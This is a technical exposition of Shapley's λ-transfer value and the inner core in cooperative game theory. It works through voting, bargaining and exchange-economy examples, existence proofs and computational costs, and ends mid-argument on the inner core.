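# Shapley's λ-transfer value and the inner core as rules for choosing weights

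## Weights, coalitions and what the rules are meant to do

The λ-transfer value and the inner core are two solution concepts in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together and what each member should get. Lloyd Shapley proposed the λ-transfer value in the late 1960s. The inner core, which the economist Cheng-Zhong Qin has studied, is a stricter version of an older test of whether some group would do better on its own. Both concepts assign each party a weight (λ is the list of weights) and pick outcomes that maximise the weighted sum of the parties' utilities. These weights matter to anyone who makes one decision for several parties and needs a reason to count one party's utility twice as much as another's. Examples include the manager of a joint venture and someone configuring an AI system that serves several organisations at once.

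### Why the numbers do not add

Three parties have to choose between two plans, x and y, by majority vote. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, give them these utilities:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan y | 0 | 0 | 15 |

x has the higher row total, 20 to 15. But if the parties share no yardstick such as money, nothing determines how a unit of party 3's utility compares with a unit of party 1's. The usual kind of utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought into game theory in the 1940s, represents how a party ranks lotteries by giving the lottery it prefers the higher expected number. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u represents a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Party 3 can therefore write 30 instead of 15 and reverse the decision, even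 though its preferences haven't changed.

The constant b is the smaller problem. Adding 100 to one party's numbers adds 100 to both rows, so the comparison doesn't change. The constant matters only when judging whether the parties share the gains fairly, because a gain is measured from a starting point. Nash solves this by setting each party's zero at the outcome where nobody cooperates. Each party's scale a is still free, and no fact about that party's own preferences determines it.

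Every sum of utilities therefore uses weights, even if nobody chose them. Simply adding the numbers means using the weights (1, 1, 1) in whatever units the parties happen to use. If the first two weights stay at 1, plan x has the larger weighted sum when the third is below 4/3, plan y does when it is above 4/3, and they tie at exactly 4/3.

If the parties can use lotteries, every mixture of the two plans becomes available. Choosing y with probability p and x otherwise gives them (10 − 10p, 10 − 10p, 15p). A set that contains all the mixtures of its members is convex, and convexity ties efficiency to weights. (An outcome is efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.) A compromise plan z worth (4, 4, 5) shows why. Without lotteries, z is efficient, since moving to x hurts party 3 and moving to y hurts the other two, but no positive weights select it. A coin toss between x and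 y is worth (5, 5, 7.5), which is better for everyone, so for any positive weights at least one of x and y has a larger weighted sum than z. Once the parties can toss the coin, z is no longer efficient.

At any efficient point of a convex set, one can draw a flat surface (a line for two parties, a plane for three) that touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. The coefficients in its equation are weights at which the point maximises the weighted sum, and mathematicians say that these weights support the point. Aumann (1983) notes in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* that if the frontier is smooth, with no corners, only one such surface exists at each point, so the weights are unique apart from a common multiple. At a corner, a whole range of weights supports the point.

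This means that the instruction to "maximise a weighted sum" does little more than rule out waste. Any efficient outcome, including one that gives nearly everything to a single party, maximises some weighted sum. The disagreement is over which weights to use, and both rules base that choice on the parties' bargaining positions.

### What each group can secure

A coalition S is any group of parties, and the grand coalition N is all of them. The feasible set V(S) contains the combinations of utilities that the members of S can secure without the others. A game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game, consists of one feasible set for each coalition.

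In the voting example, parties 1 and 2 are a majority and can pick x, so V({1, 2}) contains (10, 10) and everything below it. Parties 1 and 3 are also a majority, but they prefer different plans, so with lotteries their best options run along the line from (10, 0) to (0, 15). A party alone can guarantee itself only 0, because the other two might choose the plan it likes less.

Theorists usually require these sets to satisfy a few conditions. One is convexity, which comes from lotteries. Another is free disposal, which means that if a coalition can reach some combination of utilities, it can also reach any combination that is lower for some members and higher for none. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls this comprehensiveness. With free disposal, a negative weight can never support an outcome, because the coalition could raise the weighted sum without limit by discarding the utility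 of the party with that weight. A zero weight is still possible if the frontier has level stretches, where one party can lose without anybody else gaining. Aumann rules out such stretches, so every supporting weight is strictly positive.

Outsiders can often stop a coalition from reaching the points in V(S), although Serrano's account assumes they cannot. Kaneko and Wooders set out two readings of what a coalition can "secure" when outsiders can interfere. In the first, the coalition commits to a joint plan, and V(S) contains what that plan guarantees whatever the outsiders then do. In the second, the outsiders move first, and V(S) contains what the coalition can always achieve in reply. When the members can pass money among themselves, the two readings agree, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Without money they can differ, and a coalition's feasible set then depends on which one the analyst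 adopts.

Games with transferable utility (TU games) are the simple special case. Each coalition S has a single number, v(S), which its members can divide however they like, so V(S) is the set of all payoff combinations that add up to v(S) or less. Kaneko and Wooders explain that this requires rules that permit side payments and utilities of the form "value of the plan, plus money". Under the second requirement, each party's utility moves one for one with money, so the parties can transfer utility by paying each other. It also means that the amount a party would pay to switch from y to x does not depend on how rich it is. That is a fair approximation when the payments are small relative to the parties' incomes and a poor one when they are large.

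Few shared decisions meet both requirements, but in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*, Myerson gives two reasons to study TU games anyway. First, one number per coalition is far easier to handle than a set. Second, theorists found a way to extend any solution for TU games to NTU games, by pretending that the parties can transfer weighted utility. The λ-transfer value extends the Shapley value in this way, and the inner core extends the core.

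### The core and the Shapley value

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. In a TU game, this means that the payoffs of the members of every coalition S must add up to at least v(S). Serrano traces the idea to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881, and its game-theoretic form to Donald Gillies in 1959. The core does not require comparing one party's utility with another's, because each party only compares its own payoff with what a breakaway group would offer it.

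Allowing side payments makes the core of the voting example empty. Without them, x is the only efficient outcome in the core, because parties 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves 10 each and neither can get more anywhere else. If the utilities are sums of money and payments are allowed, the coalition values are v(N) = 20, v({1, 2}) = 20, v({1, 3}) = v({2, 3}) = 15, and 0 for each party alone. Party 3 can then offer party 1 a payment of 11 to vote for y, which leaves party 3 with 4 and makes both better off than under x. Party 2 can make a counter-offer, and so on without end. No division of the money satisfies all three two-party inequalities, because together they require payoffs that total at least 25 and there are only 20 to share.

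Shapley's value for TU games, from 1953, takes another route and always gives exactly one answer. Imagine that the parties walk into a room one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group already there. The Shapley value is each party's average over all the orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain party i, n is the number of parties, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Three parties have six orders:

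| Order of arrival | Party 1 adds | Party 2 adds | Party 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The parties carry this out by choosing x, and parties 1 and 2 each give 2.5 to party 3. Party 3 gets something even though its preferred plan loses, because either of the other parties could have formed a majority with it.

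Instead of starting from the story about the room, Shapley derived the formula from four requirements: the payoffs add up to v(N); parties who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same; a party who never adds anything receives nothing; and the value of two games added together is the sum of their values. Serrano reads the core as a prediction of which divisions will survive free bargaining and the Shapley value as a recommendation about fair shares. The two can conflict, which is why a search for weights needs both kinds of rule. In the example, parties 1 and 2 receive 15 between them but could have 20 by themselves, so they would reject the fair division.

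"Fair" should be read with caution, because equal treatment here means treating alike those parties who contribute alike, and contributions depend on who has the power to do what. In Serrano's example, a parliament of 100 seats has two parties with 46 seats each, one with 5 and three with one each. The party with 5 seats gets a third of the total, the same as each of the largest parties, since any two of those three make a majority. The one-seat parties get nothing. Kaneko and Wooders object that indifference to the names of the parties is necessary for equity but not sufficient, since the game itself may be inequitable. Suppose the voting example is changed to give each voter a veto, so that a plan needs all three votes and everyone gets 0 if they fail to agree. The Shapley value then becomes 6⅔ each, even though the plans and the preferences are the same as before.

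### Efficient and equitable at the same weights

Shapley's proposal for games without a common unit appeared first as a RAND Corporation paper and then, in 1969, in a French conference volume. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) observes that people in a negotiation compare utilities both to find which outcome yields the most in total and to judge whether the division is fair. Each purpose calls for scaling factors, and the factors that make an outcome look efficient may not make it look fair. Shapley therefore considers an outcome acceptable only if a single set of scaling factors makes it both efficient and equitable.

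An example from Nash's 1950 paper shows how the test works for two parties. Bill and Jack barter small goods, and Nash lists what each item is worth to each of them, noting that the utility scales are arbitrary. Under Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their gains, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

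To check whether the bargain is efficient, suppose Jack's utility counts r times as much as Bill's. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so it should go to Jack only if r is at least 2. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so it should go to Bill only if r is at most 3. The other goods impose looser limits. The bargain therefore maximises the weighted sum for any r between 2 and 3. There is a range of weights because the bargain is at a corner. For two parties who get nothing without each other, equity means equal weighted gains. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so 12 must equal 5r, which makes r 2.4. This is within the range, so the bargain meets both conditions.

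If Jack keeps the knife, Bill gains 6 and Jack gains 7. This bargain is also efficient when r is between 3 and 4, but the weighted gains are equal only when r is 6/7. No single r satisfies both conditions, so the bargain fails the test. The test has picked out one outcome and one ratio of weights together, without anyone first deciding how Bill's happiness compares with Jack's.

In *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart interprets Nash's solution as the point where a utilitarian, who wants the largest weighted sum of utilities, and an egalitarian, who wants equal weighted gains, agree while using the same weights. Nash's 1950 paper derives the product rule from assumptions about efficiency, symmetry and irrelevant alternatives rather than from these two criteria. Rescaling the utilities is a step in the proof. In units that put the solution at (1, 1), no feasible bargain has a sum above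 2.

With three or more parties, the smaller coalitions matter too, and an even split is no longer the obvious meaning of fair. John Harsanyi, in work that culminated in a 1963 model, kept the egalitarian idea and applied it inside every coalition, including the grand coalition. The analyst no longer had to supply the weights. In the procedure Hart (1994) describes in *The Harsanyi Value*, the analyst treats the parties' utilities as comparable at some trial weights, works out the solution, then checks whether those weights support it, and tries others if they do not. An outcome that passes this check does not depend on the units in which any party reported its utility, whereas the naive sum of 20 against 15 did. Myerson calls Harsanyi's 1963 paper the pivotal breakthrough.

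Shapley kept the self-consistent weights but changed the standard of fairness. Under his standard, an outcome is equitable if its weighted payoffs equal the Shapley value of the TU game that the weights produce. Both values meet the three minimum requirements that Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, sets for a value in NTU games. Such a value should equal the Shapley value when utility is transferable, equal Nash's solution when there are two parties, and rescale a party's payoff in the same way when that party rescales its utility.

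Shapley presents the resulting weights as a product of the solution, not as a discovery about whose welfare matters more. In the opening of the paper, which Cambridge University Press reprinted as *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), Shapley concedes that interpersonal comparison is generally thought an unsound basis for a theory and gives it a "derivative" role instead. Shapley argues that the theory still needs more than rankings of outcomes as input, because bargaining tests how strongly each side wants what it wants.

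Aumann reads Shapley as treating the weights as at least as important a part of the solution as the payoffs. He likens them to market prices, which also emerge along with the allocation they support. His own axioms, however, leave out the weights, partly because critics kept asking what they meant. Kaneko and Wooders find it hard to interpret the weighted game in terms of utility. This disagreement is awkward for anyone who wants to use the weights. The price analogy seems the safer guide, because prices reflect who owns what and people don't take them as a measure of what anyone deserves.

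The first step is to specify V(S), what each group could secure without the rest. The unanimity variant shows how much depends on this step. The second step is to find weights that make some feasible outcome both efficient and equitable. The third is to check whether any group could do better by leaving, since a fair division can still leave two parties with 15 when they could have had 20. The weights are put to use only after this check, and even then they may not be enough to determine the outcome. In the voting example without money, weights of (1, 1, 4/3) give x, y and every lottery between them the same weighted sum, so a decision-maker who kept only the weights could not tell which lottery to run.

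## Computing the λ-transfer value

The definition of the λ-transfer value is a test that a list of weights can pass or fail, so computing the value means guessing weights and correcting them. For a given λ, the λ-game is the TU game that assigns each coalition S the number

v_λ(S) = max { Σ λᵢxᵢ : x in V(S) },

which is the largest weighted sum of utilities that the members of S can reach on their own. The procedure has five steps:

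1. Guess a positive weight λᵢ for each party.
2. Find v_λ(S) for every coalition S.
3. Compute the Shapley value φ of the λ-game.
4. Divide each party's share by its weight to get the payoffs yᵢ = φᵢ/λᵢ.
5. Check whether y is in V(N). If it is, y is a λ-transfer value. If it isn't, change the weights and go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 treat weighted utility as transferable between the parties, and step 5 checks whether they can reach the resulting payoffs without transfers. The Shapley shares always add up to v_λ(N), the largest weighted sum of utilities the grand coalition can achieve, so payoffs that pass step 5 are efficient and no separate test is needed.

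In the voting example without money, the procedure finds the lottery between x and y along with the weights. At equal weights, the λ-game is the same as the game with side payments, so the shares are again 7.5, 7.5 and 5. No lottery gives the parties these shares, because party 3 gets 5 only if y is chosen with probability at least 1/3, which leaves parties 1 and 2 with at most 6⅔ each.

The failure also shows how to adjust the weights. At equal weights the best plan is x, which gives party 3 nothing. Its Shapley share is 5, which exceeds its weighted payoff, so its weight should go up. When the weight reaches 4/3, plan y is worth 20 in weighted utility, the same as x. Every pair can now reach 20, {1, 2} by choosing x and the other two pairs by choosing y, and a party alone still gets 0. The three parties' positions in the λ-game are therefore identical, and each party's share is 20/3. Dividing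 by the weights gives (6⅔, 6⅔, 5), which the parties can reach by choosing y with probability 1/3 and x otherwise. The procedure does not check whether any party would refuse this lottery, and parties 1 and 2 may well refuse it, because they could get 10 each without party 3.

### Two parties and Nash's solution

With two parties, the procedure always ends at Nash's bargaining solution. Let dᵢ be the most that party i can secure alone. The Shapley value of a two-party game gives each party what it could get alone plus half of the surplus:

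φ₁ = λ₁d₁ + ½ [ v_λ(N) − λ₁d₁ − λ₂d₂ ]

and likewise for party 2. If an outcome x passes the test, then λ₁(x₁ − d₁) and λ₂(x₂ − d₂) both equal half of the surplus. Call this amount g. It is the equal-gains condition that fixed the ratio 2.4 in Nash's barter example.

Now take any other feasible outcome z that leaves neither party worse off than it would be alone. Since x has the largest weighted sum, the two weighted gains at z add up to 2g at most. Two non-negative numbers with that sum have a product of at most g², so

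λ₁(z₁ − d₁) × λ₂(z₂ − d₂) ≤ g² = λ₁(x₁ − d₁) × λ₂(x₂ − d₂).

The weights cancel, leaving the condition that x maximises the product of the gains, as Nash's solution requires. Hart describes this condition as "equal angles", meaning that at the solution the frontier falls as steeply as the line from the disagreement point rises. Only one outcome can have the largest product, because the point halfway between two such outcomes would have a larger one. A two-party game in which both sides can gain therefore has a single λ-transfer value.

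Choi (2021), in *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory*, gives a numerical example in which the United States and the European Union each choose between attacking terrorists pre-emptively, doing nothing, and hardening their own targets. A pre-emptive attack adds 4 to each side's payoff and subtracts 6 from the attacker's. Hardening adds 6 to the payoff of the side that does it and subtracts 4 from each side's payoff, because terrorists turn to easier targets. Each side gets 2 if both attack and −2 if both harden.

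The fallback here depends on what each side threatens to do if talks fail. Each side picks the threat that most improves its own weighted payoff relative to the other's. Hardening is the best threat at every ratio of weights, so the fallback is (−2, −2). Choi fixes the European weight at 1 and varies the American weight λ. The weighted sum is largest at (−6, 6) for λ below ½, at (6, −6) for λ above 2, and at (2, 2) in between. In the middle range, dividing the shares by the weights gives (2/λ, 2λ), which is feasible only at λ = 1. No λ in the two outer ranges gives a feasible result. Both sides therefore attack and get 2 each, 4 more than the fallback.

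The argument extends to any number of parties if no group smaller than N can secure anything. The last party to arrive then contributes all of v_λ(N), so each party's share is v_λ(N)/n and the λ-transfer value maximises the product of all n payoffs. Nash's rule and the λ-transfer value can differ only when some group of more than one but fewer than n parties can secure something on its own.

### Three parties and a curved frontier

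Suppose three parties can together reach any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ≤ 1, and anything below them. Parties 1 and 2 can secure any non-negative payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 without party 3. Every other group gets 0.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the weights can be scaled to make their squares add up to 1. The weighted sum over the ball is then largest at x = λ, where it equals λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² = 1, so v_λ(N) = 1. Parties 1 and 2 alone would maximise their weighted sum by giving the whole unit to whichever has the larger weight, so v_λ({1, 2}) = m, where m is the larger of λ₁ and λ₂.

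Party 3 adds something only if it arrives last, which happens in two of the six orders, and it then adds 1 − m. Party 1 adds 1 when it arrives last, again in two orders, and m when it arrives second, just after party 2, which happens in one order. Party 2's position is the same, so

φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/3 + m/6 and φ₃ = (1 − m)/3.

The weights pass the test only if each party's share φᵢ equals its weighted payoff λᵢxᵢ, which is λᵢ² on this frontier. Since φ₁ = φ₂, λ₁ and λ₂ both equal m. The condition for party 1 becomes m² = 1/3 + m/6, or 6m² − m − 2 = 0, whose only positive root is m = 2/3. For party 3, λ₃² = (1 − 2/3)/3 = 1/9, so λ₃ = 1/3. The weights are in the ratio 2:2:1 and the payoffs are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

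If parties 1 and 2 had no option to leave party 3, all three would have equal weights and payoffs of 1/√3, or about 0.577. The option raises the payoffs of parties 1 and 2 to 0.667 each and cuts party 3's to 0.333. It is also the only reason party 3's weight is half of theirs. Parties 1 and 2 don't use the option, because they receive 4/3 between them by staying and would get only 1 by leaving.

Few games give a quadratic equation that one can solve by hand. The alternative is to start from equal weights and correct them repeatedly. On the ball, a passing λ must satisfy λᵢ² = φᵢ, which suggests replacing each λᵢ by √φᵢ:

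| | Weights | Shapley shares | Shares divided by weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | 0.430, 0.430, 0.141 | 0.744, 0.744, 0.244 | 1.167 |
| After one step | 0.655, 0.655, 0.375 | 0.443, 0.443, 0.115 | 0.675, 0.675, 0.306 | 1.006 |
| After two steps | 0.665, 0.665, 0.339 | 0.444, 0.444, 0.112 | 0.668, 0.668, 0.329 | 1.0001 |
| Solution | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1 |

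The last column is the feasibility check, since payoffs are feasible only if their squares add up to 1 or less. Each step cuts the error in the weights to about an eighth of its previous size, because the slope of √(1/3 + m/6) at m = 2/3 is 1/8.

The square root is specific to the ball and would be wrong on another frontier. A rule that applies to any frontier uses the same information to raise the weight of each party whose Shapley share exceeds its weighted payoff and to lower the other weights. These steps often converge, but convergence is not guaranteed.

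### Why some weights pass

A solution nevertheless exists under fairly mild conditions. Hart appeals to a fixed-point theorem, and the argument is short enough to give in full. It needs three assumptions:

- Each coalition's feasible set is a closed and bounded set of payoffs together with everything below it, so every v_λ(S) is finite and changes smoothly enough with λ.
- V(N) is convex. The smaller coalitions' sets need not be, because the λ-game uses only their largest weighted sums.
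- Two groups with no member in common can do at least as well together as they do apart.

Scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and for now allow some of them to be zero. For given weights λ, let x be an outcome in V(N) with the largest weighted sum. Each party's gap is its Shapley share minus its weighted payoff:

gᵢ = φᵢ(v_λ) − λᵢxᵢ.

The shares add up to v_λ(N), and so do the weighted payoffs, so the gaps add up to zero. If every gap is zero, λ passes the test. Otherwise, add each positive gap to that party's weight, ignore the negative gaps, and rescale so that the weights again add up to 1. Writing gᵢ⁺ for the gap if it is positive and for 0 if it isn't, the new weight is

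λᵢ′ = (λᵢ + gᵢ⁺) / (1 + Σ gⱼ⁺).

This rule takes a pair (λ, x) to new weights λ′ and a new outcome, which can be any outcome with the largest weighted sum at λ. At the weights (1, 1, 4/3) in the voting example, x, y and all the lotteries between them tie. A pair can therefore have many successors, so we need Kakutani's theorem rather than a fixed-point theorem for ordinary functions. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair is among its own successors if two conditions hold. Each pair's successors must form a non-empty convex set, and whenever a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their successors converge, the second limit must be a successor of the first. The successors form a convex set because V(N) is convex, so any mixture of two best outcomes is also a best outcome.

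At such a pair the weights no longer change, so λᵢ × Σ gⱼ⁺ = gᵢ⁺ for every party. Suppose some gap were positive. The gaps add up to zero, so another party would have a negative gap, and its weight would be zero by the equation. But a party with zero weight has a weighted payoff of zero, and its Shapley share cannot be negative, because adding it to a group never lowers the group's weighted sum. Its gap therefore cannot be negative, which is a contradiction. So every gap is zero, and the weights pass.

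The proof shows that some weights pass, but not how to find them. Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee that applying the rule repeatedly will bring the weights closer to a fixed point, and they may circle around it instead.

The voting example shows why V(N) must be convex. Removing lotteries doesn't change the coalitions' largest weighted sums, because a lottery never gives a larger weighted sum than the better of its two plans. The only payoffs that pass the test are still (6⅔, 6⅔, 5), but the parties can't reach them without lotteries, so this version of the game has no λ-transfer value.

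Aumann constructs a two-party game that violates the other two assumptions and also has no value. Each party can guarantee itself 0 alone, but together they can reach only the points on or below the curve x₁x₂² = −1, where both payoffs are negative. At the weights that support any point on this curve, party 2's weighted loss is exactly twice party 1's. The Shapley value requires the two losses to be equal, so no point on the curve is a λ-transfer value. Aumann calls the example "highly pathological", and it is hard to see why the two parties would negotiate.

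Convexity is a more practical concern in markets. An exchange economy is a model in which parties trade goods they already own. Yannelis (1983), in *Existence and Fairness of Value Allocation without Convex Preferences*, reports that Shapley's existence theorem covers such an economy if the set of attainable utilities is convex and compact (closed and bounded). He also reports that Kannai and Mantel had shown that this set can fail to be convex whatever utility functions one chooses, even when each party has well-behaved preferences. Shafer (1980), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of Value Allocation*, avoided this problem by measuring utility in income, so that a bundle's utility to a party is the least the party would have to spend, at given prices, to get something it likes as much.

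Shafer's result applies to a looser concept than Shapley's. The analyst may choose any utility function that ranks the bundles correctly, whereas Shapley's theorem takes each party's utility scale as given except for its zero and its unit. Shafer's result therefore proves that a value exists for some representation of the parties' tastes, but it is less informative about parties whose attitudes to risk the analyst has measured. If the parties can use lotteries, V(N) is convex anyway and Shapley's theorem is enough.

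Yannelis drops the assumption of convex preferences as well, but in the resulting solution supply and demand balance only approximately. The parties may together demand more goods than exist, by at most (l + 1) × √n × the size of the largest endowment, where l is the number of goods and n the number of parties. If endowments stay bounded as the economy grows, the excess per party shrinks towards zero, because √n grows more slowly than n. The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, but it adjusts prices, whereas the argument above adjusts weights. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, extend the existence result by starting from the moves open to each party instead of from feasible sets. Their theorem includes games that pass through a series of changing situations.

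### Parties with zero weight

A small change to the ball example shows why the existence proof had to allow weights of zero. Suppose parties 1 and 2 can reach, without party 3, any non-negative payoffs with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. They could get no more than this with party 3 present, so party 3 has nothing to offer them.

With the squares of the weights again adding up to 1, v_λ(N) is still 1, and v_λ({1, 2}) is now √(1 − λ₃²). Party 3's Shapley share is therefore

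φ₃ = (1 − √(1 − λ₃²)) / 3,

which is never more than λ₃²/3. Its weighted payoff is λ₃². Whatever positive weight party 3 has, its share is at most a third of what the weighted sum would give it, so every positive weight is too large. The only weights that pass are (0.707, 0.707, 0). Parties 1 and 2 get 0.707 each, and party 3 gets nothing.

Step 4 fails when party 3's weight is zero, because dividing its share by its weight gives 0/0. This matters little on the ball, where the outcome with the largest weighted sum gives party 3 nothing. But on a frontier with level stretches, the equation 0 × x₃ = 0 holds for every payoff x₃, so the test does not determine what party 3 should receive.

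Shapley's original definition allowed zero weights. Aumann excludes them, calling their intuitive meaning "murky" and noting that they had played no significant role in economic and political applications until then. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) also requires every weight to be strictly positive. This stricter definition is easier to interpret, but the general existence theorem no longer holds under it. For instance, the modified ball example has no λ-transfer value with strictly positive weights.

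Kern's *The Shapley transfer value without zero weights* (1985) gives conditions under which a solution with all weights positive exists. The fixed-point argument itself suggests one sufficient condition for a party to have a positive weight, which is that it would still add something to at least one group's weighted sum if its own weight were zero, whatever the other weights are. At zero weight, its Shapley share would then be positive and its weighted payoff zero, so the gap would be positive and the weights would not be a fixed point. The condition holds if the others always need the party for something they want.

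Kern also identifies a class of games, called "cardinal-convex", in which any λ-transfer value with positive weights lies in the core. In these games, whatever payoffs two overlapping coalitions S and T can achieve separately, added together, can also be achieved by adding payoffs available to their union and their intersection. Taking the largest weighted sums on both sides of this condition shows that, in the λ-game, a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The Shapley value of such a game lies in its core, so a λ-transfer value with positive weights lies in the core of the original game. The voting example is not cardinal-convex, because at the weights (1, 1, 4/3) party 3 adds 20 to party 1 alone but nothing to parties 1 and 2 together.

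### More than one solution

With three or more parties, different weights can pass the test and lead to different outcomes. Even parties with the same tastes and resources can receive different payoffs. Shafer found a case of this with a zero weight and asked whether it could also happen when every weight is positive. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, showed that it can.

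A version of their economy with simple numbers has two goods and four parties. Party 1 owns one unit of the first good, party 2 owns one unit of the second, and parties 3 and 4 own nothing. If a party consumes a of one good and b of the other, its utility is (a + b)/2 for parties 3 and 4, and ((√a + √b)/2)² for parties 1 and 2. All four parties get the same utility from a given bundle with equal amounts of both goods. But a unit of one good alone is worth ½ to party 3 or 4 and only ¼ to party 1 or 2.

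With equal weights, party 3 adds ¼ only to a group that contains exactly one of the owners and not party 4, because the group can then give its single good to someone who makes better use of it. Likewise, party 4 adds ¼ only to a group that contains exactly one owner and not party 3. The Shapley shares are 11/24 for each owner and 1/24 for each of the other two. These payoffs are feasible, since each party can consume equal amounts of both goods, so they are a λ-transfer value.

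If party 4's weight is instead anything below ½ and the other weights stay at 1, even a single good has less weighted value with party 4 than with its owner. No group would then give party 4 anything, so party 4 adds nothing to any group and its share is 0. Party 3 no longer has a rival and gets 1/12, while the owners still get 11/24 each. These payoffs are also feasible, so these weights also give a solution. Swapping parties 3 and 4 gives a third.

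A low weight is therefore self-justifying. Party 4's low weight gives it little influence on the weighted sum, so nothing in the test raises the weight again. Even the outcome does not determine Party 4's weight, since weights of 0.1 and 0.4 lead to the same payoffs.

Scafuri and Yannelis conclude that the example undermines the idea that the weights meaningfully compare utilities. They note that competitive market equilibrium, the Shapley value with transferable utility and Nash's solution all treat identical parties alike. Aumann is less troubled that a game can have several solutions. He compares the value to civil law, where more than one rule can apply to the same case and courts can reach different verdicts without making the law incoherent. On this view, each list of weights is a criterion for comparing utilities, and a compromise is reasonable if at least one criterion supports it.

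That defence suits a theory of acceptable compromises better than it suits someone who needs a single list of weights, who must add a rule for choosing among the solutions. A natural rule is to give identical parties identical weights. In this economy, parties 3 and 4 then get equal payoffs, but two outcomes remain. If everyone has the same weight, parties 3 and 4 get 1/24 each. If they each have a weight of 0.1 and the owners keep a weight of 1, parties 3 and 4 add nothing to any group, so they get nothing and the owners get ½ each, which is also feasible. A search that starts from either set of weights stops at the corresponding outcome, so the result depends on where the search starts.

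### The cost of computation

Step 2 takes most of the computation. With n parties there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and finding v_λ(S) for each one requires an optimisation. The ball example has seven coalitions, of which only two can secure more than 0. Ten parties have 1,023 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and 30 have more than a billion. All the optimisations have to be solved again for every new guess at the weights.

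The objective is always a weighted sum, so the difficulty of each optimisation depends on how the analyst describes the feasible sets. If V(S) is convex and has a manageable description, standard software finds the maximum quickly, even with thousands of variables. Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to build a plant, lead to constraints like those in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*, and computing each v_λ(S) then requires a search that can take exponentially long in the worst case. These choices also leave gaps in V(N), and the existence theorem applies only if the parties allow lotteries to fill them.

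Sampling avoids computing v_λ for most coalitions. A party's Shapley share is its average contribution over all orders of arrival, so its average contribution over a random sample of orders is an unbiased estimate. Each order involves only the n coalitions that form as the parties arrive, the last of which is always N. The parties' contributions in any order sum to v_λ(N), so the estimated shares do too, and the gaps still add up to zero.

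The number of orders needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Take as the yardstick for each party its range, the difference between the most and the least it can add to any group. The table shows roughly how many optimisations are enough to put every party's share within a given fraction of its range, with 95 per cent confidence for all the parties together:

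| Parties | All coalitions | Sampling, within 5% of the range | Sampling, within 1% of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | no saving | no saving |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 25,000 | 635,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 41,000 | 1,030,000 |

With ten parties it is simpler to solve every coalition, but with 30 that is impossible and sampling makes the calculation feasible. Sampling errors can still matter for a party with a small share. In the ball example, party 3 adds between 0 and 1/3, so an error of 5 per cent of that range is about 0.017, which is 15 per cent of its share of 0.111 and carries over into the weights.

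Drawing new orders for each guess would make the shares jump between guesses and could stop the weights from settling. Using the same orders throughout removes the jumps, although the final answer still contains sampling error. Interchangeable parties reduce the computation without adding error. If 20 parties consist of two sets of ten, with identical positions and equal weights within each set, only a coalition's number of members from each set matters, so 120 optimisations replace about a million.

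Describing the feasible sets may take longer than optimising over them. Someone has to judge what each group could secure without the rest, which for ten organisations means 1,023 judgements, mostly about arrangements that will never exist. Sampling reduces the number of groups to consider but doesn't help judge what each one could do.

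## Testing the weights against groups that might leave

The λ-transfer value fixes fair shares without checking whether some group could do better alone. The inner core supplies that check. An outcome x in V(N) is in the inner core if there are strictly positive weights λ for which

Σ λᵢxᵢ ≥ v_λ(S) for every coalition S,

where the sum runs over the members of S. The left side is the weighted total that the members of S receive under x, and the right side is the most they could reach without the others. In other words, x lies in the core of the λ-game. For the grand coalition the two sides are equal, because x is feasible, so x is also efficient.

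In the voting example without money, the λ-transfer value (6⅔, 6⅔, 5) fails for any weights because parties 1 and 2 could get 10 each. Plan x, which gives (10, 10, 0), passes. With the first two weights at 1, parties 1 and 3 can reach a weighted sum of 10 by choosing x or 15λ₃ by choosing y, and they already have 10 under x. Their inequality therefore holds if λ₃ is at most 2/3, and so does the one for parties 2 and 3. The core was empty with side payments because money transfers one for one, which forces the three weights to be equal. Without money, λ₃ can be low enough that party 3 can't offer party 1 or 2 enough to tempt them away from x.

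Every outcome in the inner core is also in the core. Suppose a coalition S had an alternative y in V(S) that gave each member more than x does. Multiplying by the positive weights and adding up would give

Σ λᵢyᵢ > Σ λᵢxᵢ ≥ v_λ(S).

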